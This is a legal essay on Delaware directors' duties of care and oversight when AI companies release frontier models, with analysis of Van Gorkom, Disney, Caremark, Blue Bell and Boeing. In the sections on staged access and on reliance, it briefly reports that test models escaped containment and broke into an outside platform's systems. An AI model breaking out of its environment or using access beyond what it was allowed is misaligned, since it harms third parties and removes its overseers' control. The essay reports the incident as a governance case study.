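# What information boards need to meet a duty of care over AI model releases

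## Boards, Delaware duties and the decision to release a model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. When a company finishes one, it must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. The board of directors has final legal authority over that decision, as it does over the rest of a corporation's business. Most of the largest American developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions, provided the directors informed themselves first. What directors must do to inform themselves about a frontier model depends partly on company law and partly on how AI companies test their models.

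### What a board does

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and supervise the officers who run the company. Most directors work part-time. They meet several times a year, do much of their work in committees, and rely on a packet of papers they receive before each meeting, called the board packet. Delaware's corporation statute requires only that the business run under the board's direction, so directors can and do delegate nearly all of it.

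Boards keep a fairly short list of decisions for themselves. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual list for a venture-backed startup: hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and guiding long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. Product releases are not on it. Delaware law does not reserve release decisions to the board either, and it does not require an AI company to have a board safety committee. Fan and Nguyen want legislators to amend corporate law to require one at AI startups.

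Directors who delegate depend on the people they supervise for most of what they know. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered it in doing its job. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had his job back and a new board was in place. The reason the directors gave was about information, though the affair was also a power struggle, which is how most accounts treat it.

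### Delaware and the main AI companies

An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and courts then apply that state's law to the duties of its directors. Delaware is the usual choice for large companies. It has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges sit without juries, and a deeper stock of decided cases on directors' duties than any other state. The position of the main developers in late 2026 is this:

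| Company | State of incorporation | Form | Stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | Public since November 2026 |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Private |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Public |
| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Public |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Texas | Ordinary corporation | Public since June 2026 |

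Meta's entry is the one to recheck before relying on it, because press reports in early 2025 said the company was considering a move to Texas. SpaceX is the exception. Its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes it as "a Texas corporation." SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, under an *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) that identifies xAI's holding company as a Nevada corporation. The deal closed on February 2, according to Nevada records described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. Texas codified its own version of the business judgment rule in 2025, so Delaware cases can guide but do not bind a court judging SpaceX's directors.

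Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock offering, gives that benefit as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so its directors now also answer to public investors.

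In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the public benefit form with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above what the board's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. The public benefit form is meant to give directors more discretion. It lets Anthropic's board hold back a profitable model mainly to protect the public. Alphabet's board could also hold one back, but it would have to justify the delay as good for stockholders in the long run.

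OpenAI's arrangement is stricter and more complicated. It has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the business, OpenAI Group. Both entities are incorporated in Delaware (The Fletcher School, *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*). The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). When the company reorganized in October 2025, it made commitments that are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under one of them, the Group's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Altman has since ruled out a stock listing in 2026, citing safety work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

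*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes both companies' structures to their founders' doubt that the profit motive could keep the risks of AI in check. It predicts that the structures will fail anyway, because technology companies that supply money and computing power, and employees who hold equity, will push toward profit as hard as any stockholder. That may be right, but even if the structures hold, they only settle whose interests directors may weigh and don't ensure that the board sees a worrying test result. Directors of a public benefit corporation still need that information, because Delaware's statute protects them when they balance those interests only if their decision was informed and disinterested, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve.

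### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care is one of two basic duties that Delaware directors owe. It requires them to inform themselves and deliberate carefully before making a decision. Directors breach it only through gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means conduct far outside what reasonable directors would do, close to reckless indifference.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the benefit of the company and its stockholders, ahead of any private interest. A director who votes for a contract because a relative will profit from it breaches this duty, even if the director studied the contract carefully. Loyalty also includes the duty of oversight, or Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Chancery case. Under this duty, directors must try in good faith to set up and monitor a system that reports the company's central risks to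 them.

Under the business judgment rule, a court reviewing a challenge to a board's decision presumes that the directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. The challenger must show otherwise. If the challenger fails, the court upholds even an unwise decision unless no rational purpose could explain it.

Suppose the directors of an AI company learn from their testers that a new model can help criminals break into computer networks. They hear how the safeguards work and how often they fail, question the head of safety and an engineer who opposes the release, and then approve it. Three months later, a gang gets around the safeguards and shuts down a hospital. A Delaware court would almost certainly not hold the directors liable for judging wrongly. Now suppose the directors had approved the same model in two minutes, while the testers' finished results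 sat unread in the company's offices. The harm is the same, but stockholders who sue now have an argument that the business judgment rule's presumption should no longer protect the directors. Whether they win depends on whether the missing facts were material and reasonably available, which is the test for an informed decision. Even if they win on that point, they may recover no money, because many corporate charters exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care.

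A recent Delaware ruling shows how much courts defer to directors. On August 13, 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against current and former Boeing directors over the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. According to a law firm's summary, published as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), the law requires directors to make a good-faith effort, not to be omniscient or infallible. Boeing's own lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also stress the court's deference under the business judgment rule, though they have an interest in reading the ruling broadly. The claims concerned oversight, where a plaintiff must prove bad faith, so the ruling does not settle how much a board must know before it makes a decision of its own.

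Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, warn that the rule of deference does not protect directors who "rubber-stamp" managers' technical assessments without probing whether they are complete. They think minutes protect nobody if they show only that the chief technology officer gave an update on AI and the board took no action. They contrast these with minutes in which directors ask about a backlog in checking the company's models, request written answers within 30 days and schedule a follow-up. This is practitioners' advice, and no court has endorsed those particular minutes. Still, stockholders who suspect wrongdoing can demand board records before they sue, so the record of what directors asked, and when, often becomes the main evidence.

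### From finished training to general access

A company usually widens access to a model in stages between the end of training and public launch, and someone makes a decision at each stage.

Testing comes first and often starts before training has ended. Staff, sometimes with outside specialists, run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which abilities require which safeguards and on who decides. Safety staff and senior managers then normally decide whether the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. Under OpenAI's main framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group makes this decision.

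Next, employees use the model internally for their own research and code, increasingly as an agent that acts on its own for hours. Managers usually approve this step without a board vote, and it can look minor because no customer has access yet.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are a strong reason to take these early stages seriously. On July 21 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has reconstructed the sequence, largely from the company's own disclosures. On June 27 OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber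 evaluations on July 7. Employees made all of these choices before the launch review, where a board would normally first look at a model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors knew of the earlier containment failures.

In the third stage, limited access, the company gives the model to chosen customers, researchers or government testers. It can watch how they use the model, which provides evidence that no laboratory test can, and it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Executives generally choose who gets access and on what terms.

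The developer then gives general access, which lets anyone use the model through an app or a programming interface. A few developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this can't be undone because nobody can recall the copies. The developer publishes a system card at launch, a public document on the model's tests and safeguards. Some companies also write a risk report, in which they go beyond test scores to argue how much risk remains and why it is acceptable. A director who first reads the system card on launch day gets the information too late to use it in the release decision.

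The chief executive or another senior officer usually makes the final decision on general access, after advice from safety staff. The board's role varies by company, from voting on the release to being notified afterward. OpenAI's directors have unusual power because the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can order further safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay. He added that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. The dates and reasons are not public, but the testimony establishes that directors can slow a launch by asking for information, without voting against it.

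Delaware's courts have not yet said what a board must know before it approves or reviews a model release for the law to treat its judgment as informed. Coleman and colleagues, writing in June 2026, knew of no final Delaware decision applying even the duty of oversight to a failure of AI governance, and they expect judges to apply existing principles unchanged when such a case comes. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final ruling on either the duty of care or the duty of oversight in connection with a model release. Any answer therefore has to come from cases about other businesses.

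## What Delaware courts mean by an informed decision

In the leading case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union Corporation, a railcar leasing company, were grossly negligent when they approved its sale at a two-hour meeting. According to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a set of law school readings that reprints the opinion, *Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts imposed monetary liability on disinterested directors (those with no personal stake in the decision) for breaching the duty of care.

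### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use up its tax credits. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was close to the retirement age of 65 and began to think about selling to a company that could use them. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated whether Trans Union's own cash flow could pay off the loans for a buyout, and found that this would be easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom based his price of $55 on what a buyer could borrow and had the controller run a similar calculation at that price, but nobody worked out what the company was worth.

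On September 13, 1980, Van Gorkom took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker accepted the price within a week and wanted the board's answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. Van Gorkom called a special meeting for noon on Saturday and told almost nobody what it was for. An hour before the meeting, he presented the offer to his senior managers, and nearly all of them opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low.

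Nine of the ten directors came. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. He did not mention that he had proposed the $55 price himself or explain how he had chosen it. The directors had no written summary and no valuation, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. Romans told them that his studies had not valued the company. He thought $55 was "in the range of a fair price," though "at the beginning of the range," and nobody asked him why. Several directors said a lawyer warned them that they might be sued if they turned the offer down. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

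The offer was 48% above the last closing price and 39% above the highest price of the previous six years, and holders of nearly 70% of the shares later voted for it. The trial judge ruled for the directors, who had considered the deal on three occasions over four months. The Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority found that the directors had not learned what part Van Gorkom played in starting the sale and setting the price, and did not know what the company was worth. It held that they were grossly negligent to approve the sale without this information after two hours, with no notice and no emergency.

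Justices McNeilly and Christie dissented. McNeilly accepted the majority's statement of the rule but thought its treatment of the facts read "like an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury." The five inside directors had worked for the company for a combined 116 years, and the outside directors had a combined 78 years' experience as chief executives. In July the directors had reviewed a five-year forecast, and in August Van Gorkom had presented an 18-month study of the company's subsidiaries by the Boston Consulting Group. After the vote, the investment bank Salomon Brothers listed more than 150 possible buyers, but none of them made a better firm offer.

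The majority answered McNeilly's point about experience in a footnote, noting that neither the forecast nor the consultants' study put a value on the company and that nobody mentioned either at the meeting. The same answer would apply to a board of AI experts who had not heard the results for the model they were voting on.

### Which facts decided the case

Neither the opera party nor Van Gorkom's approaching retirement decided the case, although the court called the retirement noteworthy. The unread contract matters less than it seems to. The majority said that directors need not read every contract word for word, but they do need some evidence from the time that they knew what they were approving. The court also declined to require an outside valuation or a fairness opinion (a banker's letter saying that a price is fair). It thought that insiders were often better placed than outsiders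 to gather the relevant information.

The twenty-minute talk is harder to classify. The court objected to it because Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he was describing, so the directors were relying on someone who did not know the facts. The court did not hold that directors must receive information in writing.

The directors lost because they did not know the value of the company, which their decision depended on, and a few questions would have shown them how little support there was for the price. If they had asked Van Gorkom where the $55 came from, his earlier silence would not have mattered. If they had asked Romans for details of his study, the court thought, he would presumably have called his calculations rough and preliminary, and told them that senior managers widely considered the offer inadequate. No director asked whether the finance department could do a valuation in the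 roughly 36 hours left before Pritzker's deadline, and the board did not consider asking Pritzker for more time.

The court also judged the decision on what the directors could have known on September 20. They had learned most of the missing facts by late January, after stockholders sued, and they voted for the sale again. The majority accepted that a board can sometimes cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it in time. Trans Union's board couldn't, because by then the company had no safe way out of its contract. An AI company that has published a model's weights is in a similar position, because it cannot take them back. One that offers the model only through its own service can still withdraw it, so its directors have a better chance of curing a badly informed approval if they act promptly on what they learn.

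### Materiality, availability and gross negligence

The court applied the rule that directors must inform themselves, before making a business decision, "of all material information reasonably available to them." A plaintiff challenging the decision must show that the missing fact was material, that the directors could reasonably have obtained it, and that their failure to obtain it was grossly negligent.

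The main limit on what directors must know comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early decision in the litigation over the severance package that the Walt Disney Company paid to Michael Ovitz, its president for little more than a year. The court said that a board is responsible only for material facts within its reasonable reach. A fact is material if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors who are deciding with care. The court treated the possible cost of Ovitz's contract as material largely because it was so big.

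On that definition, a test in which a new model breaks into a company network unaided is plainly material to a decision to release it, because the result bears on lawsuits, regulation and whether the launch makes business sense. A slightly lower score on a coding benchmark usually isn't material. Most test results fall between these two, and their importance depends on what the directors are deciding. For example, a weakness in the safeguards that hardly matters while fifty trusted customers have access may matter a great deal when anyone can sign up.

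"Reasonably available" information includes what a board could get by asking, as well as finished documents. Trans Union had no valuation, and the court blamed the directors for never requesting one. By the same reasoning, a board could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had run an obvious safety test if the company's staff could have run it before the launch. A deadline is also a weak excuse. The court expected Trans Union's board to consider asking for more time even though Pritzker had set the deadline, and an AI company usually picks its own launch date. A study that would take two years, or one that depends on a competitor's secrets, is not reasonably available. This reasoning extends a merger case to product testing, which no Delaware court appears to have done for an AI model.

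Most challengers fail to prove gross negligence. The law firm Simpson Thacher quotes a common definition: "reckless indifference to or a deliberate disregard of the whole body of stockholders," or conduct outside the bounds of reason. Under an older formula, which the *Van Gorkom* majority repeated, the test is whether directors had so little information that their judgment was "unintelligent and unadvised." A director who reads a 200-page test report and misses a warning on page 140 has been careless at worst. Directors who vote without hearing any results, when the results are ready and nobody is pressing them to decide, come much closer to gross negligence.

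Courts look only at how the directors decided. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) quotes the court's statement in *Brehm* that due care in decision-making "is process due care only." A judge would therefore ask what the directors learned about the network attack and how they used that information. The judge would not review whether they should have launched anyway, unless the decision was irrational.

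If a challenger proves gross negligence, the directors lose the business judgment rule's presumption, but they can still avoid liability by showing that the transaction was entirely fair, in both its price and the way they handled it. Uebler recounts that in litigation over the sale of the film company Technicolor at $23 a share, the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1993 that the directors had breached their duty of care, and that the stockholder did not have to prove an injury to shift the burden onto them. The trial judge then found the sale entirely fair, and the directors paid nothing. The fairness test suits a sale, which has a price and a counterparty, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to the release of a model.

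### Disney and the gap between good practice and liability

The stockholders in *Brehm* got permission to rewrite their complaint, and the case went to a 37-day trial. In 1995, Disney had hired Ovitz, who had run Hollywood's leading talent agency, on a contract that promised him a large payment if the company dismissed him without fault. It dismissed him fourteen months later with a package worth about $130 million. The stockholders argued that the board's compensation committee had approved the contract without finding out how much an early dismissal could cost.

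In its 2006 ruling, the Delaware Supreme Court described the information an ideal committee would have had. An expert would have helped prepare a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz would receive in every foreseeable situation, including dismissal in each of the contract's first five years. Someone who understood the figures would have explained them to the committee, and the spreadsheet would have been included in the minutes. The court said this record would have left nothing to litigate about what the committee knew.

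The real committee did much less. Its process looks surprisingly like Trans Union's in some respects:

| | Trans Union board, September 1980 | Disney compensation committee, September 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of meeting | About two hours | One hour, with other business |
| Notice of the subject | None for most directors | Phone calls six weeks earlier |
| Full contract | No director read it | Members received no draft at the meeting |
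| Other papers | None | A summary of the terms |
| Expert help | Nobody invited the company's investment bank | A pay consultant was available by phone, but nobody called |
| The crucial figure | Nobody had valued the company | Members had enough information to estimate the payout |
| Ruling | Gross negligence | No breach |

The committee knew from the summary that the cash part of the severance could reach about $40 million. Two members had worked with the consultant in the preceding weeks to value the stock options, and they explained the results to the others. Much of the evidence for this came from trial testimony because the minutes gave little detail, but the court found it sufficient.

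In 2005 the trial judge had said more bluntly that boards keep the protection of the business judgment rule if they decide in good faith, even when they fall "significantly short of the best practices of ideal corporate governance" (quoted in Cadwalader's *The Disney Decision*, 2005). Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Chancery Court in Disney Affirms Business Judgment Rule Deference* (2005) made the same point to clients in its heading, which said that failing to follow best practices is not the same as breaching a duty.

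Open Casebook invites students to retell the Disney story from the plaintiffs' side and see whether the two processes were really so different. The challenge is fair, because at Disney, too, senior executives had objected at first and nobody told the board. But the table shows one large difference. People at Disney had done the relevant calculation and passed on the answer, while at Trans Union there was no answer to pass on.

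According to the casebook, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on *Van Gorkom*'s facts today, even without the now-standard charter exemption from damages. On this view, courts have kept the doctrine but apply it more leniently. *Disney* is good evidence for this teacher's prediction, although *Van Gorkom*'s holding on the duty of care still stands. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains more generally that judges always review directors' conduct by a more forgiving standard than the one directors are meant to meet. *Van Gorkom* is therefore still useful for working out what directors should ask about a model, but it is a poor guide to whether they will pay damages for not asking.

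### Relying on the company's safety team

Few directors can check a model's test results themselves. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation code, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on outsiders if they reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's expertise and if the company chose that person with reasonable care. When the court decided *Van Gorkom*, the only outside experts the section named were accountants and appraisers, but the legislature widened it in 1987.

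In *Brehm* the court set out what stockholders must allege, with specific facts, to get past a board's reliance on an expert. They need at least one of the following, as Uebler lists them:

1. The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
2. They did not rely in good faith.
3. They had no reasonable belief that the advice was within the expert's competence.
4. The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame for that.
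5. The directors ignored a material and available subject so obvious that the omission was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.
6. The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

Suppose the head of safety at an AI company tells the board that a new model stays below the company's threshold for cyber risk, and recommends release. The head of safety is an employee, owns company stock and reports to a chief executive who is eager to launch. Section 141(e) does not require the board to get a second opinion, though common sense would suggest one. The statute lists employees among the people directors may rely on and does not mention independence. As worded, its conditions about expertise and careful selection apply only to outsiders. The *Van Gorkom* majority's trust in well-placed insiders also supports the view that the directors start out protected.

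Directors can lose the protection for relying on a safety team in several ways. If they know that managers cut the testing from six weeks to five days, or that the team was ordered to find the model safe, it is hard to argue that they relied on the team in good faith. If the team is made up of software security specialists and the question is whether the model helps people make pathogens, the directors need some reason to believe the team is competent to answer it. *Brehm*'s fifth ground is probably the most useful to a stockholder in an AI case. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of their environment, a board that approved a highly capable agent without raising containment would struggle to argue that the subject was obscure, even if the safety team's presentation never mentioned it.

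A report must also address the question before the board. The *Van Gorkom* majority refused to treat Romans's remarks as a report under section 141(e), because he had studied whether a buyer could finance the deal, while the board needed to know what the company was worth. A safety team's report can have a similar gap. A finding that a model falls below an internal threshold concerns the company's own policy, and may be weak evidence of how much harm the model could do once the public has it. Directors who use the finding to judge that harm are relying on it for something the team never examined. The court wanted reliance to be "good faith, not blind," which requires directors at least to ask what a test was designed to find out.

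A director's own expertise can make it harder to justify relying on outside advisers. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the 2004 *Emerging Communications* case, in which a Delaware court held that a director who was an investment professional could not use a banker's fairness opinion as a defense. By analogy, a machine-learning professor on an AI company's board might have less right to accept a weak evaluation than a retired banker on the same board. The analogy is loose because the court found a breach of loyalty or good faith, and the dispute involved much more than the duty of care.

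Some boards will also want an outside evaluator, and the duty of care applies to choosing one. According to the National Law Review, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge thinks the business judgment rule does not cover a board's choice of outside expert, because the statute refers to reasonable care. If a board let the product team pick the most lenient testing firm, a court could scrutinize that choice more closely than the decision to release the model.

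Directors with a personal interest in the launch may be unable to rely on section 141(e), because the Court of Chancery has limited it to disinterested directors in duty of care cases. In *Valeant*, a director who had voted with his colleagues to give themselves bonuses argued that he had relied on a pay consultant, but the court made him return his $3 million. Uebler argues that this limit appears nowhere in the statute and punishes honest people for their advisers' mistakes. Under the current cases, though, a director whose own firm will earn a large fee if a model launches on time may be unable to use the safety team's advice as a defense. Ordinary stock ownership does not raise the same problem, because every other stockholder shares the gain.

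### Public benefit corporations and section 365

Section 365 of the Delaware code requires the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. There is no formula for this, so a court could not easily say that a board had given the public 10% too little weight, and the legislature did not ask courts to make that judgment. The section instead protects directors whose balancing decision is "informed and disinterested" and within the bounds of sound judgment.

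A director who was not informed cannot claim that protection because the company exists to benefit humanity, or because the decision happened to strike a sensible balance. The section does not define "informed," but the natural reading is that legislators borrowed the word from the cases on the duty of care. If so, the limits in *Brehm* and the leniency of *Disney* also apply. Directors who fall outside the protection have not automatically breached a duty. Presumably the ordinary rules apply to them, and a challenger must still prove gross negligence.

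Section 365 changes what counts as material. A test might suggest that a model would make certain frauds against elderly people cheaper, with little chance that anyone could trace them to the company. For Alphabet's directors, the result matters to the extent that it could eventually hurt the company, through its reputation or new regulation. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of the people affected even if the harm never affects the company, and they can't weigh a harm they haven't heard about. OpenAI Group's charter has its directors consider only the mission on safety and security questions, so facts about safety are nearly all they have to consider.

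### From an informed decision to safety evidence

It is tempting to conclude that Delaware law already obliges directors to see the safety evidence before they approve a frontier model. The argument would run like this:

1. Directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them before they make a business decision.
2. A board that votes to release a model makes a business decision.
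3. Evidence about what the model can do, and how well its safeguards work, is material to that decision.
4. The evidence is reasonably available by the time of the vote.
5. Directors who vote without seeing it are grossly negligent, even if officers have assured them that the model is safe.
6. So directors must see the safety evidence before they approve a release.

The first premise is settled law, and the second is hard to dispute if the board actually votes. The premise that test results are material is strong when they concern serious dangers, and stronger for a public benefit corporation, but it does not cover every score in a long test report. The premise that the results are available is safe for tests that staff have finished. It is more doubtful for tests that nobody has run, because the challenger has to show that the company could have run them in time.

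The fifth premise is the weakest. In *Disney*, committee members relied on their colleagues' spoken account of a consultant's analysis, and the court accepted this. A board can likewise vote without opening the underlying reports if a head of safety who has read the results explains what the tests covered, what they found and how the safeguards failed. The premise holds only when the speaker offers a bare conclusion, doesn't know the results, or leaves out a danger that any attentive director would have asked about. No Delaware case requires directors to read the safety evidence themselves, but before they approve a release they need to hear its substance from someone who knows it and ask how that person reached the conclusion.

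Even this duty applies only when the board votes. Delaware's merger statute required Trans Union's directors to approve the sale themselves, so they could not have left the decision to Van Gorkom, the chief executive. No such statute covers model releases, and if the chief executive decides alone, the directors have made no decision that a court could find uninformed.

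## Deciding on a release versus overseeing those who decide

Stockholders can still sue directors who leave model releases to the chief executive, but they have to rely on the duty of oversight, which is much harder to breach than the duty of care.

William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, drew this line in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which gave the duty of oversight its other name, the Caremark duty. He separated losses that follow from a board's decision from losses that follow from "unconsidered inaction," and noted that most corporate decisions never reach the directors. The law requires the board itself to authorize only the most significant acts, and his examples were mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. A routine model upgrade is not comparable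 to these. A company's first release of model weights might be a fundamental change in its business, but no Delaware court appears to have considered the point.

Suppose two AI companies release equally dangerous models, and criminals use both to attack hospitals. At the first company, the directors approved the release after a ten-minute presentation that left out the failed safeguard tests. At the second, the chief executive approved it alone, and the directors heard nothing. The first board may have been grossly negligent. The second board is in a safer legal position even though it did less, because stockholders would have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

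### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Caremark International sold home health care, including growth hormone treatment. Federal law barred it from paying doctors to refer Medicare and Medicaid patients, but it had consulting and research contracts with doctors who prescribed its products. Prosecutors alleged that it paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid governments and insurers about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

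The directors had done a fair amount to keep the company within the law. The company had a guide to lawful contracts, which its lawyers updated most years, and an outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls. Experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. Allen thought a court was very unlikely to find that the directors had breached their duty. He approved a settlement in which the company changed some of its practices and the directors paid nothing.

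The case is famous for Allen's view that directors in general must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reporting system that brings them timely and accurate information about its compliance with the law and its business performance. He left the level of detail to the board's business judgment. The Delaware Supreme Court had written in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion need not operate a "corporate system of espionage," but Allen read this narrowly.

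Allen described all this as part of the duty of care. The Delaware Supreme Court moved it to the duty of loyalty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about the bank AmSouth, which had paid $50 million in fines after its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Under *Stone*, directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways:

1. They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls."
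2. They set up such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention.

Directors are liable for failed oversight only if they knew they were not meeting their obligations. AmSouth's directors won because they had approved compliance procedures and relied on periodic reports about them. Treating failed oversight as a breach of loyalty rather than care also means that directors can owe damages for it, because the charter exemption for breaches of care does not cover breaches of loyalty.

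### Blue Bell and mission-critical risk

For years, courts dismissed nearly every Caremark claim at the outset. The best-known exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products gave people listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead.

According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers received positive listeria results from an outside laboratory on January 20 and 24, 2014. The board met on January 29, but the results don't appear in the minutes. The company had ten positive tests that year, but in September the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well." In early 2015 the listeria outbreak killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

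The lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder's real complaint was that the company's controls had worked badly. Strine disagreed, because the complaint described a board with no system of its own. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it to the board. The directors had no schedule for discussing it, and their minutes showed no regular discussion. They answered that the company had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine thought the manuals and inspections showed only what managers were doing. He added that managers at any company are likely to mention some operational issue at every board meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if such briefings were enough.

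Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, and later cases use the phrase for any risk so central that the board itself must have a way of hearing about it. He did not say that the board's system must work well. In 2015 the Court of Chancery had dismissed a similar claim against General Motors' directors, although customers had died. GM's board did receive reports on risk, and the stockholders argued that it should have had a better system.

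Model safety is probably as central to Anthropic, which sells access to a single family of models, as food safety was to Blue Bell. The argument is a little weaker for Alphabet, which has many other products. But Boeing also has several lines of business, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, still treated airplane safety as mission critical. If a frontier developer's board had no safety committee, no regular discussion of model safety and no required reports on it, it would look a lot like Blue Bell's board.

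### Business risk and legal violations

Directors' duty of oversight does not cover all serious risks equally. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, its stockholders argued that the directors had failed to monitor the danger. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and the court considered monitoring business risk fundamentally different from monitoring legal violations. Banks make money by taking risks, and a judge looking back can rarely tell a bad decision from bad luck, but directors have no discretion to knowingly break the law.

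Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, relies on this distinction and quotes a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The court said in that ruling that how much to spend on preventing outsiders' crimes against the company's interests is a question of business risk where no statute or regulation applies. Directors of an AI company would surely cite the ruling if criminals misused a model. The stockholders' best answer is that the model, like contaminated ice cream, is the company's own product and injured the public.

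That answer is weaker for AI companies because Blue Bell and Boeing sold heavily regulated products and had trouble with their regulators. An AI company can release a model that helps people make pathogens without clearly breaking any law, and a court might then treat the board's failure to monitor the danger as a failure to monitor business risk. Laws that require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks partly address this problem, because a developer that fails to do so breaks the law whatever its model does.

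The line between legal risk and business risk is also not entirely firm. Allen's reporting system covered business performance as well as legal compliance. Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, a warning can count if it shows that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma," which means serious harm to the company. The SolarWinds judge could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for ignoring a business risk in bad faith, but knew of no Delaware case that had imposed such liability.

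### Boeing's two cases

The same judge ruled on two sets of oversight claims against Boeing's directors, and the board had a very different safety reporting system each time. The two rulings are the closest Delaware law comes to an experiment on how a board's safety reporting affects such claims.

Neither case had reached trial. The claims belonged to Boeing, so the stockholders first had to show that most of its directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. To do that, they needed specific facts suggesting that those directors were likely to be liable. At this stage a judge assumes well-supported allegations are true, so what follows about the board's conduct is partly the stockholders' account.

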